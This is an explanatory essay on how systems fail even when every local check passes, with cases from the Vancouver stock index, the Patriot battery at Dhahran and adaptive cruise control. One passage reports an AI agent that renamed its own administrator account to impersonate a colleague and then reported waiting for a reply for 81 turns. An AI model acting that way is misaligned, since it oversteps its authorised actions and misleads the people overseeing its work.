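# How systems fail when every local check passes

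## What is a local check, and what does a pass leave open?

A local check is a test, review, limit or validation applied to one part, step or change by itself, such as a trial run of a single program function or a measurement of one bolt. A system can fail even when every part has passed its local check. Reliability engineers, control engineers and programmers have studied such failures for decades, and the problem now also applies to AI systems that carry out long tasks in many small steps.

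### The Vancouver index

In January 1982 the Vancouver Stock Exchange started a new share index at 1000 points. Its computer recalculated the index from its previous value whenever a share price changed. On Friday 25 November 1983 the index closed at 524.811. Over the weekend the exchange corrected it to 1098.892. Share prices had risen a little in those 22 months, and the apparent collapse came from errors in the arithmetic.

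The computer calculated each index value to more decimal places than it stored. National Law Review's *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?* (2018) quotes a 1983 Wall Street Journal example in which an index of 540.32567 became 540.325, where rounding would have given 540.326. Cutting off digits like this, called truncation, never raises a positive number. Each stored value was within a thousandth of a point of the value the computer had just calculated, so every update would have passed an individual check to that tolerance. But the next update started from the truncated value, and nothing restored the missing fraction.

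Three numbers give the size of the loss. The computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985), in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, an unpublished note, put the average loss per update at 0.00045 points: if the computer carries four decimals and drops the last, the dropped digit is anything from 0 to 9, and 4.5 on average. The Journal reported 2,800 recalculations on an average day. Twenty-two months contain roughly 460 trading days. So:

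0.00045 × 2,800 × 460 ≈ 580 points

The recorded gap was 1098.892 − 524.811, or 574.081 points.

The closeness of the match is partly luck. The Journal's example has five decimals, and dropping two digits instead of one would bring the estimate to about 640. The loss was also uneven. According to the Toronto Star, which Floyd quotes, the index stood at 725 instead of 960 after a year, a loss of 235 points, which leaves 339 for the next ten months. Even so, truncation alone accounts for a loss of the right size, so we need not suppose a second mistake.

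### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which are near-synonyms in everyday English. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In Vancouver the fault was the instruction to truncate. The error was the stored index value, which was slightly low after one day and hundreds of points low by late 1983. The failure was the wrong index that the exchange published. One system's failure can also be a fault for another system. If a trader's program had taken the index as its input, the exchange's failure would have been a fault for that program.

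Many chains stop early. The program may overwrite a wrong value before anyone needs it, or no user may request the data that contains it. A fault can also remain in a working system for years without producing an error. Such a fault, harmless until particular conditions occur, is a latent defect. Avižienis and colleagues call it a dormant fault and use "latent" for errors that nobody has detected. According to Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, a dormant fault becomes active in response to a specific trigger and may go dormant again once the trigger is gone.

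National Law Review gives an example from Germany, where a party needs at least 5% of the vote to enter parliament. In 1992 officials reported that the Green Party had reached the threshold in a regional election, then discovered that the computer had rounded the party's share up. The software had been in use for years without anyone noticing the rounding, which did no harm until a party fell just short of 5%.

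According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that survive in large programs depend on rare and complex combinations of internal state and outside requests. This makes them hard to reproduce even after they have caused trouble, and a tester who does not know of them is unlikely to trigger them.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses "error" and "fault" differently. It follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international software vocabulary in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form that error takes in the software. This nearly reverses the order of cause and effect, which matters when comparing incident reports.

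Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the sense of Avižienis and colleagues to AI. An AI model is a trained function that turns an input, called its context, into an output. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and decides when it stops. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds storing state, timing validation and recovering from failures to the harness's duties, so much of what people call an agent's behaviour comes from conventional code. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating model and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

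One run they describe has all three links of the chain. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the directory. The error was its working assumption that it had asked Alex Turner, and the failure was the unfinished task. The renaming worked and the message was sent, so a check on whether each action succeeded would have passed both.

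### What a check compares

A check compares work with a standard, usually a specification, which states what the part or system is meant to do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can fail because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose.

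Whether the program or its specification was at fault in Vancouver depends on what the exchange asked its programmers for. If it asked them to keep three decimals and drop the rest, the program passed verification and the specification was wrong. If it asked for an index that followed share prices, the program was wrong. The German case shows that programmers should not always round. Rounding would have prevented most of the Vancouver index's loss, but it produced a false result in an election with a legal threshold, so whoever chooses the method has to know what the number is for.

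The common checks on software differ in how much of the system they take in:

- A unit test runs one small piece of a program, often a single function, on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones.
- An integration test runs several pieces together.
- In a code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into the program.
- Monitoring measures the system in use, for instance its response times and the number of requests that end in an error message.

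A unit test of the Vancouver index calculation would have passed if it allowed a tolerance of a thousandth. An integration test covering a day's trading would have been more likely to catch the error, but the day's loss was about 1.3 points in 1000, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements without an independent figure for comparison. Monitoring would have shown that the computer was working properly and publishing its numbers on time. A code reviewer could have spotted the truncation, but to see that it mattered, they would also have had to realize that the output was fed back in as input more than a million times.

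The exchange needed the index to follow share prices over months. That is a system-level property, meaning it is true or false of the whole system and no single part can guarantee it. Another example is that no order is billed twice. Even if the function that sends out bills is perfect, this property depends on how often other parts of the system call it, so no number of unit tests of that function can establish the property. An integration test can, if it covers enough of the system for long enough, but a test of two parts out of twenty is still a local check on that pair.

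A commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly makes the same argument about AI systems that run continuously. Validating each step shows whether an output is acceptable or an action is allowed, but not whether the sequence of decisions still makes sense. Monitoring likewise catches failures that interrupt execution, but a system can process requests efficiently while its results drift from their purpose. The commentary includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

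### What a pass leaves open

The most familiar gap is the cases nobody tried. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 580 years, even for a function this small with no memory of earlier calls. Testers therefore choose a sample. If they draw it at random, with inputs in the same proportions as in actual use, the results help them estimate how often the function will fail. If they pick the cases that occurred to them, a pass is evidence about those cases and, less directly, about similar ones.

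More testing against a specification won't check a property that the specification omits. Wang and colleagues write the specification of an agent's task as S = (G, I, 𝒜, B), where G is the goal, I the conditions that must hold throughout, 𝒜 the set of authorised actions and B the budget. Suppose the wrong colleague in the chat had replied with the repository's location, and the agent had then copied the repository and started the server. A check on G alone would have passed, even though an administrator's account still carried another employee's name. Changes to the user directory lay outside 𝒜, and only a check that covered 𝒜 would have caught them. Avižienis and colleagues consider it especially important for safety and security to check that a system does no more than its specification allows. Such checks are easy to leave out because the list of things a system should not do has no obvious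 end.

Finally, a pass records how a part behaved in its surroundings at the time, and those surroundings may change even if the part does not. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added resets to the harness to compensate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of an assumption that can go stale, because the reason for the unchanged resets shifted when a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran in the same harness. The change can also come from inside the system, when altering one part breaks something that used to work in another. Programmers call this a regression, and it is why they repeat old tests after every repair.

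### From "accepted" to "certain"

A check usually has one of two results, pass or fail, but the judgement behind it comes in degrees. Suppose a reviewer approves any work she thinks is at least 90% likely to be right. She gives the same pass to one item at 91% and another at 99.9%. The chance of a false pass, where the check passes but the work is wrong, is 9% for the first item and 0.1% for the second, a ninetyfold difference.

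The lost information would be useful later, for example if the two items turn out to contradict each other. If exactly one of them is wrong, and the reviewer's probabilities were sound and independent, the odds are about 99 to 1 that it is the first. Someone who has only the two approvals would have to guess, with even odds. Often a yes-or-no decision is unavoidable, since a change either goes into the program or stays out. But the record of that decision can still include the reviewer's confidence, provided that her stated confidence is informative, since numbers made up to fill in a form would be worse than none.

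The Vancouver computer did the same thing with digits. It shortened 540.32567 to 540.325 when storing it, and the next calculation used the stored figure as if it were exact. In AI agents the stored item is often a sentence. Wang and colleagues observe that ordinary integrity checks can confirm that the sentence hasn't been altered since the agent stored it, but not that it is true, which depends on its source and meaning. An agent may read a doubtful statement, save it to memory and act on it much later, when nothing in the saved text marks it as doubtful. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking. They say system A's trust in system B can be measured by how little provision A has for B's failures, and a step that treats "accepted" as "certain" has no such provision.

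A pass also doesn't show which of two kinds of doubt remains. One is random variation, the scatter among cases that no one can predict individually, such as the digit the computer dropped at a given update. The other is lack of knowledge about a fact that is already settled, such as the average of those dropped digits. That average was 4.5, not zero, from the first day, and a few minutes' thought would have revealed it. Repetition reduces the first kind of doubt but leaves the second unchanged or multiplies it. Over some 1.3 million updates, the random part nearly cancelled out. If the digits varied independently, the scatter in the total would be about a third of a point. The unnoticed average produced the other 580 points.

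Five mechanisms can turn these gaps into the failure of a whole system. The doubt left after each check adds up across many parts. Feedback enlarges small errors over time. Parts that each meet their specification interact badly, for instance because one does not meet another's assumptions. Several checks miss the same kind of fault. People or machines work to pass the check instead of serving its purpose.

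## How does the doubt left by each passed check add up across many parts?

A pass makes it less likely that an item is defective. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. Suppose that 10% of the items reaching a check are defective and that the check has a miss rate of 20%, meaning that it passes one defective item in five. Suppose also that it passes every sound item. Of 1,000 items, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. The check passes 20 of the defective items and all 900 sound ones, so 20 of the 920 passes are false:

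P(defective | pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 0.022

For a single item, cutting the chance of a defect from 10% to 2.2% may be good enough. But if a machine is built from 100 passed items, the chance that all are sound is about 0.978¹⁰⁰, or 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that at least one is defective.

The 2.2% depends on the share of incoming items that are defective as well as on the check. If only 1% were defective, the same check would leave defects in 0.2% of the items it passed, and the chance of at least one defect in the machine would be 18%. A check that was adequate for a careful supplier can therefore become inadequate when the supplier changes, even though its miss rate stays the same.

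Improving the check enough to solve the problem is hard. For a 99% chance that all 100 parts are sound, the miss rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.09%, or one defect in 1,100. Adding a second check with a 20% miss rate would cut the machine's chance of containing a defective part from 89% to 36%, but only if the two checks miss defects independently, and checks often miss the same ones.

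The 89% figure is also correct only if defects occur independently. The average is 2.2 defective parts per machine either way, because averages always add. But if defects come in bad batches, most machines will have none and a few will have dozens.

### The series rule

Rocket engineers faced the same arithmetic in the 1940s. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all exploded on the launching pad or fell early into the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. In their account, Robert Lusser was called in as a consultant and worked out why good parts were not enough. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, says instead that Lusser worked on the V-1 within the German programme, set out the rule later in the United States, and may have owed it to earlier V-1 work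 by a colleague, Erich Pieruschka.

Reliability here has an exact meaning, which *Reliability is a new science* (2026) traces to a report by AGREE, an American military advisory group. It is the chance that a system will do its job for a given length of time, in given surroundings, without once failing. A series system is one that works only if every part works. If the parts have reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, Lusser's rule gives the reliability of the whole as their product:

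R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a system needs all of its hundred parts to work, and each independently works 99% of the time, the whole system works about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To bring the system up to 99%, each part would have to reach about 99.99%. Jones notes that missiles had many more components in series than piloted aircraft did, so each component had to be orders of magnitude more reliable.

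The product rule is correct only if the parts fail independently. The computer-checked proof of the rule in *Towards the Formal Reliability Analysis of Oil and Gas Pipelines* (2014) assumes mutual independence. Without that assumption, the reliability of 100 parts at 99% could lie anywhere between 0 and 99%. It is 99% if all the parts fail on the same occasions, for instance because of a shared power supply that cuts out 1% of the time. It is 0 if no two parts ever fail together, since each part then fails on a different 1% of occasions and there is always one that has failed. Shared causes of failure therefore make a series system more reliable than the product rule predicts, but they make a system less reliable when one part is supposed to take over from another that fails.

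### Tolerances

The series rule treats a part as either working or failed. But many parts deviate slightly from their design, within a permitted limit called a tolerance, and these deviations add up in the assembled product. Mechanical engineers call this tolerance stack-up.

Take 100 parts laid end to end, each of which may be up to 0.1 mm too long or too short. In the worst case all of them are at the same limit, and the total is 100 × 0.1 = 10 mm out. That is very unlikely if the deviations are independent and centred on zero, because long parts mostly offset short ones. Engineers then often use the root sum of squares:

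√(0.1² + 0.1² + … + 0.1²) = √(100 × 0.01) = 1 mm

The choice of method affects cost, because a designer who needs the total to be within 1 mm can keep the 0.1 mm tolerance under the second method but has to demand 0.01 mm from every part under the first.

Even when the parts are independent, the total error can exceed 1 mm. How often it does depends on how the lengths are spread within the tolerance. JCGM (2008), the guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for several such distributions. If the lengths follow a bell curve with the 0.1 mm limits at three standard deviations, about 0.3% of assemblies will be more than 1 mm out. If every length within the limits is equally likely, about 8% will be, even though the parts pass the same inspection.

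Combining tolerances by root sum of squares fails when the parts share a bias. Suppose a misplaced stop on a cutting machine makes each of 100 parts 0.05 mm too long. Every part passes, using only half its tolerance, but the assembly is 5 mm too long, five times what the root sum of squares allowed for.

If b is the average error per part and s is the standard deviation around that average, the total error for n independent parts is roughly

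n × b ± √n × s

Across n parts, total random error grows with the square root of n, while total shared bias grows with n. The two are equal when n = (s/b)², where s is the scatter of a single part and b is the bias in each part. If the bias is a tenth of the scatter, the totals are equal at 100 parts, and at 10,000 parts the total bias is ten times the random error. A bias that small is almost invisible in any one part and would barely show in the average of 100 measured parts, but it would be obvious from measuring one finished assembly of 10,000.

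### The general formula

Most results are not simple sums of lengths. An engineer may calculate a power from a voltage and a resistance, or a volume from three dimensions, and a given error in one input may matter much more than the same error in another. JCGM's law of propagation of uncertainty covers these cases, and JCGM (2023) still includes it in the guide. For a result y calculated from inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is:

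u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here u is the standard uncertainty, which is the doubt about a value expressed as a standard deviation. The sensitivity cᵢ is how much y changes per unit change in xᵢ. The correlation r runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the errors in two inputs vary together. The first sum adds up the inputs' separate contributions. The second contains the covariance terms, one for each pair of inputs, and is zero if all the correlations are zero. The uncertainty in y is then the root sum of squares of the input uncertainties, each weighted by its sensitivity.

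A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, so even weak correlations matter. If n inputs have equal uncertainty u, a sensitivity of 1 and the same correlation r between every pair, the formula becomes

u(y) = u × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × r])

With 100 inputs, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 mm, the total uncertainty is 1 mm for r = 0 and 10 mm for r = 1, matching the two ways of adding tolerances. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between any two parts, raises the total from 1 mm to 3.3 mm.

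The JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series to make a 10,000-ohm reference. A laboratory calibrates all of them against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. The uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm, because if the standard is slightly off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction. Someone who treats the ten uncertainties as independent gets 0.32 ohm, which understates the total uncertainty about threefold even though every calibration certificate is correct.

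JCGM also shows how to avoid estimating correlations by making the shared cause a separate input. The reference resistance is then ten times the standard's value plus ten small independent differences. Its sensitivity to the standard's value is 10, so multiplying the standard's uncertainty of 0.1 ohm by 10 gives the 1 ohm directly. This works only for shared causes that the analyst has thought of.

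A shared error can also cancel, depending on how the system combines its parts. If an engineer measures two lengths with the same badly marked ruler and subtracts one from the other, a constant offset disappears from the difference. In the formula, one sensitivity is +1 and the other is −1, so the covariance term is negative.

The formula is a straight-line approximation of y over the range of the errors, and JCGM adds terms for cases where y curves strongly. The formula also describes doubt, so it is a poor way to handle a known error. JCGM advises against widening the stated uncertainty to cover a known bias, except in very special circumstances, so the factory with the misplaced stop should move it.

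### What testing can show about rare failures

All these calculations need failure rates or uncertainties for the parts, and for software those usually have to come from tests. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and n tests drawn at random from such inputs all pass. The probability of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

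(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that a program fails on at most 1% of inputs. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on at most one in a million inputs would take about three million tests.

If each of 100 parts passes 300 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the system's failure probability, the same as for each part. Adding the parts' limits would wrongly give 100%. The limit is the same because the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, and the probability that every part passes all 300 tests is that product raised to the power 300. This assumes that the parts fail independently, that the tests resemble real use, and that the system fails only when a part does, which rules out failures caused by the way parts interact.

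Some reliability requirements in civil aviation are too strict for tests to establish. American regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would usually destroy the aircraft, have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, and if 100 failure conditions each just met the target, their combined rate would be one in ten million flight hours.

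By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

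Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayes' rule. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must either watch the system run for a billion hours without failure or have other strong grounds for confidence.

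Finding and removing faults makes a program more reliable, but too slowly to meet a very strict requirement. Butler and Finelli use data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet their requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that show up most often are removed first, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In one military control system they examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

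Regulators rely on a good development process to supply the missing confidence in aircraft software, because they cannot measure its failure rate directly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of only 92%. They consider even this optimistic, because the next product is never quite like the previous ones.

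Some demanding targets remain within reach despite these results. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a useful figure can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them. They write that cheaper computers allow far more simulated testing, but that doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the test results is correct.

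The chance that an analysis is wrong can add more risk than the failure rate it reports. Suppose an analysis concludes that a system fails once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the true rate is one in 100,000. The probability of failure in the next hour is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the claimed figure. The 1% is illustrative, but Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses of this kind as "so often wrong".

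### When the product rule is too gloomy

The best-known case of the series rule giving the wrong answer is the Apollo programme, whose first attempt at a Moon landing, Apollo 11, succeeded. Jones reports that Lusser announced, based on his calculations, that the plan to reach the Moon would fail, and went back to Germany. NASA says in its guide to probabilistic risk assessment that early estimates of the chance of a successful return trip were "disappointingly low (and suspect)" and that it gave up such calculations for about two decades. The details are uncertain, and another version of NASA's guide introduces the story with "Legend has it".

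Jones blames conservative failure rates for the parts when predictions understate a system's reliability. Rounding every estimate in the safe direction biases them all the same way, and the error compounds when they are multiplied. If 1,000 parts each have a true reliability of 99.99%, the product is about 90%, but it drops to about 37% if a cautious engineer enters 99.9% for each part.

Giving up the calculation also left NASA without an agreed estimate of the risk. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA then resumed quantitative risk assessment.

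Even with accurate inputs, the product overstates the danger if it counts every defect as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in some 5,000 years of running. If a defective part in the machine with 100 passed parts has a 5% chance of causing trouble in a given year, the chance of trouble in the first year is about 10%, far below the 89% chance that a defect is present. Over 50 years without repairs, it rises to 87%. Wide use has the same effect as long use, because a fault that appears once in 5,000 years will appear about twice a year among 10,000 running copies.

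A system can also survive the failure of a part. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the crew took refuge in the lunar module and came home. The tank was a part in series for landing on the Moon, so its failure ended the mission, but the crew had a second vehicle to keep them alive. The same equipment therefore needs a different calculation for each purpose.

Repair also affects the chance of overall success. If each of 100 steps goes wrong 1% of the time, but someone corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, that chance rises from 37% to 90%. AI agents can sometimes undo their own mistakes, so multiplying their success rates step by step may mislead. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program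 for a long time and see no failure from it.

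## When do small accepted errors grow over time instead of cancelling?

When a factory lays 100 bars end to end, an error in the length of one bar does not affect the length of the next. In many other processes, each step inherits the errors of earlier steps. A navigator may plot each position from the previous one, for example, and an AI agent may build on its own earlier output. How much a step enlarges or shrinks the error it inherits can then matter more than the new error it adds.

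### The error recursion

Let Eₙ be the error after n steps. Suppose each step multiplies the error it receives by a and adds a new error no larger than e:

|Eₙ₊₁| ≤ a|Eₙ| + e

The factor a is the step's gain, the amount by which it enlarges or shrinks an error in its input. Testing a step with a correct input measures e but not a, because a correct input contains no error to multiply.

If the process starts with no error, the bound is e after one step, ae + e after two, and a²e + ae + e after three. Summing this series gives

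|Eₙ| ≤ e(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

or simply ne when a = 1. This is the worst case, in which all the errors push the same way. If the new errors are instead random, independent and centred on zero, with standard deviation s, the variance of the total follows a matching recursion:

Vₙ₊₁ = a²Vₙ + s²

The square root of Vₙ gives the typical size of the error.

| Gain a | Worst case, 20 steps | Worst case, 100 steps | Typical, 20 steps | Typical, 100 steps |
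|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8e | 10e | 2.3s | 2.3s |
| 1 | 20e | 100e | 4.5s | 10s |
| 1.1 | 57e | 138,000e | 14.5s | 30,000s |

Every step in the table could have passed the same check, with the same limit e.

At a gain of 1, random errors partly cancel, as they do in the line of bars. At a gain of 1.1, cancelling barely reduces the total, because the first of 100 errors has grown about 12,500-fold by the end and the last few are far too small to offset it. If e and s are equal, the worst case is never more than about 4.6 times the typical error, however long the process runs.

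A gain below 1 keeps the error bounded, but the bound can still be large. If each step adds an error of at most e and the gain is a, the bound is e/(1 − a), which is 10e for a gain of 0.9 and 100e for 0.99. A constant bias of size e is enough to bring the error to this bound. The Vancouver index had a constant bias and a gain of about 1, so its error kept growing.

An outside measurement can lower the gain. Suppose that after each step someone takes an independent reading of the true value, accurate to within e, and moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards it. This removes a fraction K of the existing error and adds K times the error in the reading:

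|Eₙ₊₁| ≤ (1 − K)(a|Eₙ| + e) + Ke = (1 − K)a|Eₙ| + e

The recursion is the same as before, with a replaced by (1 − K)a. If a is 1.1 and K is 0.2, the new gain is 0.88, and the worst case after 20 steps falls from 57e to 7.7e. The readings don't have to be more accurate than the steps, but they do have to be independent of the estimate. A reading calculated from the estimate would share its error, so moving towards it would correct nothing.

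### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the battery handled time.

After the Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would be at the next radar pulse if it were a Scud, and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, like one third in decimal, and the computer's registers had room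 for only 24. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Each tick of the clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. GAO lists the effect on the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
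| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli forces recorded a 20% shift in the Patriot's range gate after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift is proportional to running time, GAO estimated that this would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

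The distances in the table imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text puts the Scud's speed at roughly 3,750 miles per hour (1,680 metres per second), which would make the last shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift was five times what the system could tolerate.

Skeel points out a puzzle in this account. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both clock times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and an error that small wouldn't matter. Skeel reports that when the programmers modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the clock's accumulated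 error no longer cancelled. A test of the new routine alone would have shown an improvement. GAO does not mention this partial update, and Skeel attributes it only to "further inquiries".

The battery's running time mattered as much as the arithmetic. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe, move often, and operate for only a few hours at each site. After eight hours the error was measurable, but the system could still track a target, so it could have passed even an eight-hour test against a Scud.

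Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the crew had done this every eight hours, the shift would never have exceeded 20%. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, but its officials did not calculate when tracking would fail, because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

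Because of the timing error, the battery never tried to hit the Scud. An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks, though, since Skeel notes that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Disturbances that grow from car to car

An error recursion can also run from one object to the next, as in a line of cars. Suppose the lead car briefly slows down, and each driver behind it changes speed by 1.1 times as much as the car in front. After 20 cars, the disturbance is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as large, so a dip of 5 km/h at the front becomes one of more than 30 km/h at the back.

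Any one of these cars may pass a sensible test of whether it settles at the right distance behind a leader at constant speed and recovers from a small disturbance. Engineers call this behavior local or plant stability. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car, which is usually a stricter requirement.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, compare the two conditions in a simple model. Each car aims for a time gap T behind the next, and adjusts its speed with a response time τ. The car is locally stable for any positive T and τ, but the line is string stable only if

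T ≥ 2τ

With a time gap of 1.4 seconds and a response time of 1.2 seconds, each car in the model is locally stable but amplifies speed variations that repeat about every 13 seconds by a factor of 1.1. The gain is lower at other frequencies, and rapid fluctuations die out. Without faster responses, the gap would have to be 2.4 seconds to make the line string stable. Ignoring the length of the cars, that would reduce a lane's capacity from about 2,600 cars an hour to 1,500.

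Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed but slows it when necessary to maintain a gap behind the vehicle ahead. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most runs, one test car followed a lead car through set changes of speed. The lead car either moved to a new speed and held it for at least 30 seconds, or slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. Satellite receivers recorded the cars' positions and speeds.

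The researchers did not have access to the manufacturers' control software, so they fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and analysed the model's stability. In these models, all seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances.

They then tested one of the results directly with seven identical cars behind a leader, all at the shortest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one before, and the last dropped below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system handed control to the driver. The 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.

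The direct evidence that errors grow down a long line of cars comes from one car model at one setting. In simulations, a longer following distance slowed the growth for most of the cars. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the tests also did not compare cruise control with human drivers, who might have done worse.

Later road tests support the finding for commercial systems. Ciuffo and others found string instability again in ten cars at a Hungarian proving ground in 2021, according to a review by Korbmacher and colleagues. Other data in the review suggest that long enough time gaps can make commercial systems stable. Cars that exchange data by radio do better still, because a following car can react to braking before its own sensors detect the change in distance. In one set of trials, radio communication allowed gaps of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary systems.

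Whether human drivers damp disturbances better than cruise control remains unsettled. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a line of 25 human-driven cars damped small disturbances. When they simulated cruise control using parameters from Gunter and colleagues, the disturbances grew into six bands of slow traffic. They suggest that people leave disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds, which absorb some of the braking. But this compares real drivers with simulated cruise control, and human drivers can also amplify disturbances. In a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and others, described by Korbmacher and colleagues, 22 people drove on a circular track and a traffic jam formed without any obstacle. Part of the difference may be the shape of the road. A disturbance on a straight road passes each car once and leaves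 the line at the back, but on a ring it can go round repeatedly, so even a gain slightly above 1 can make it large.

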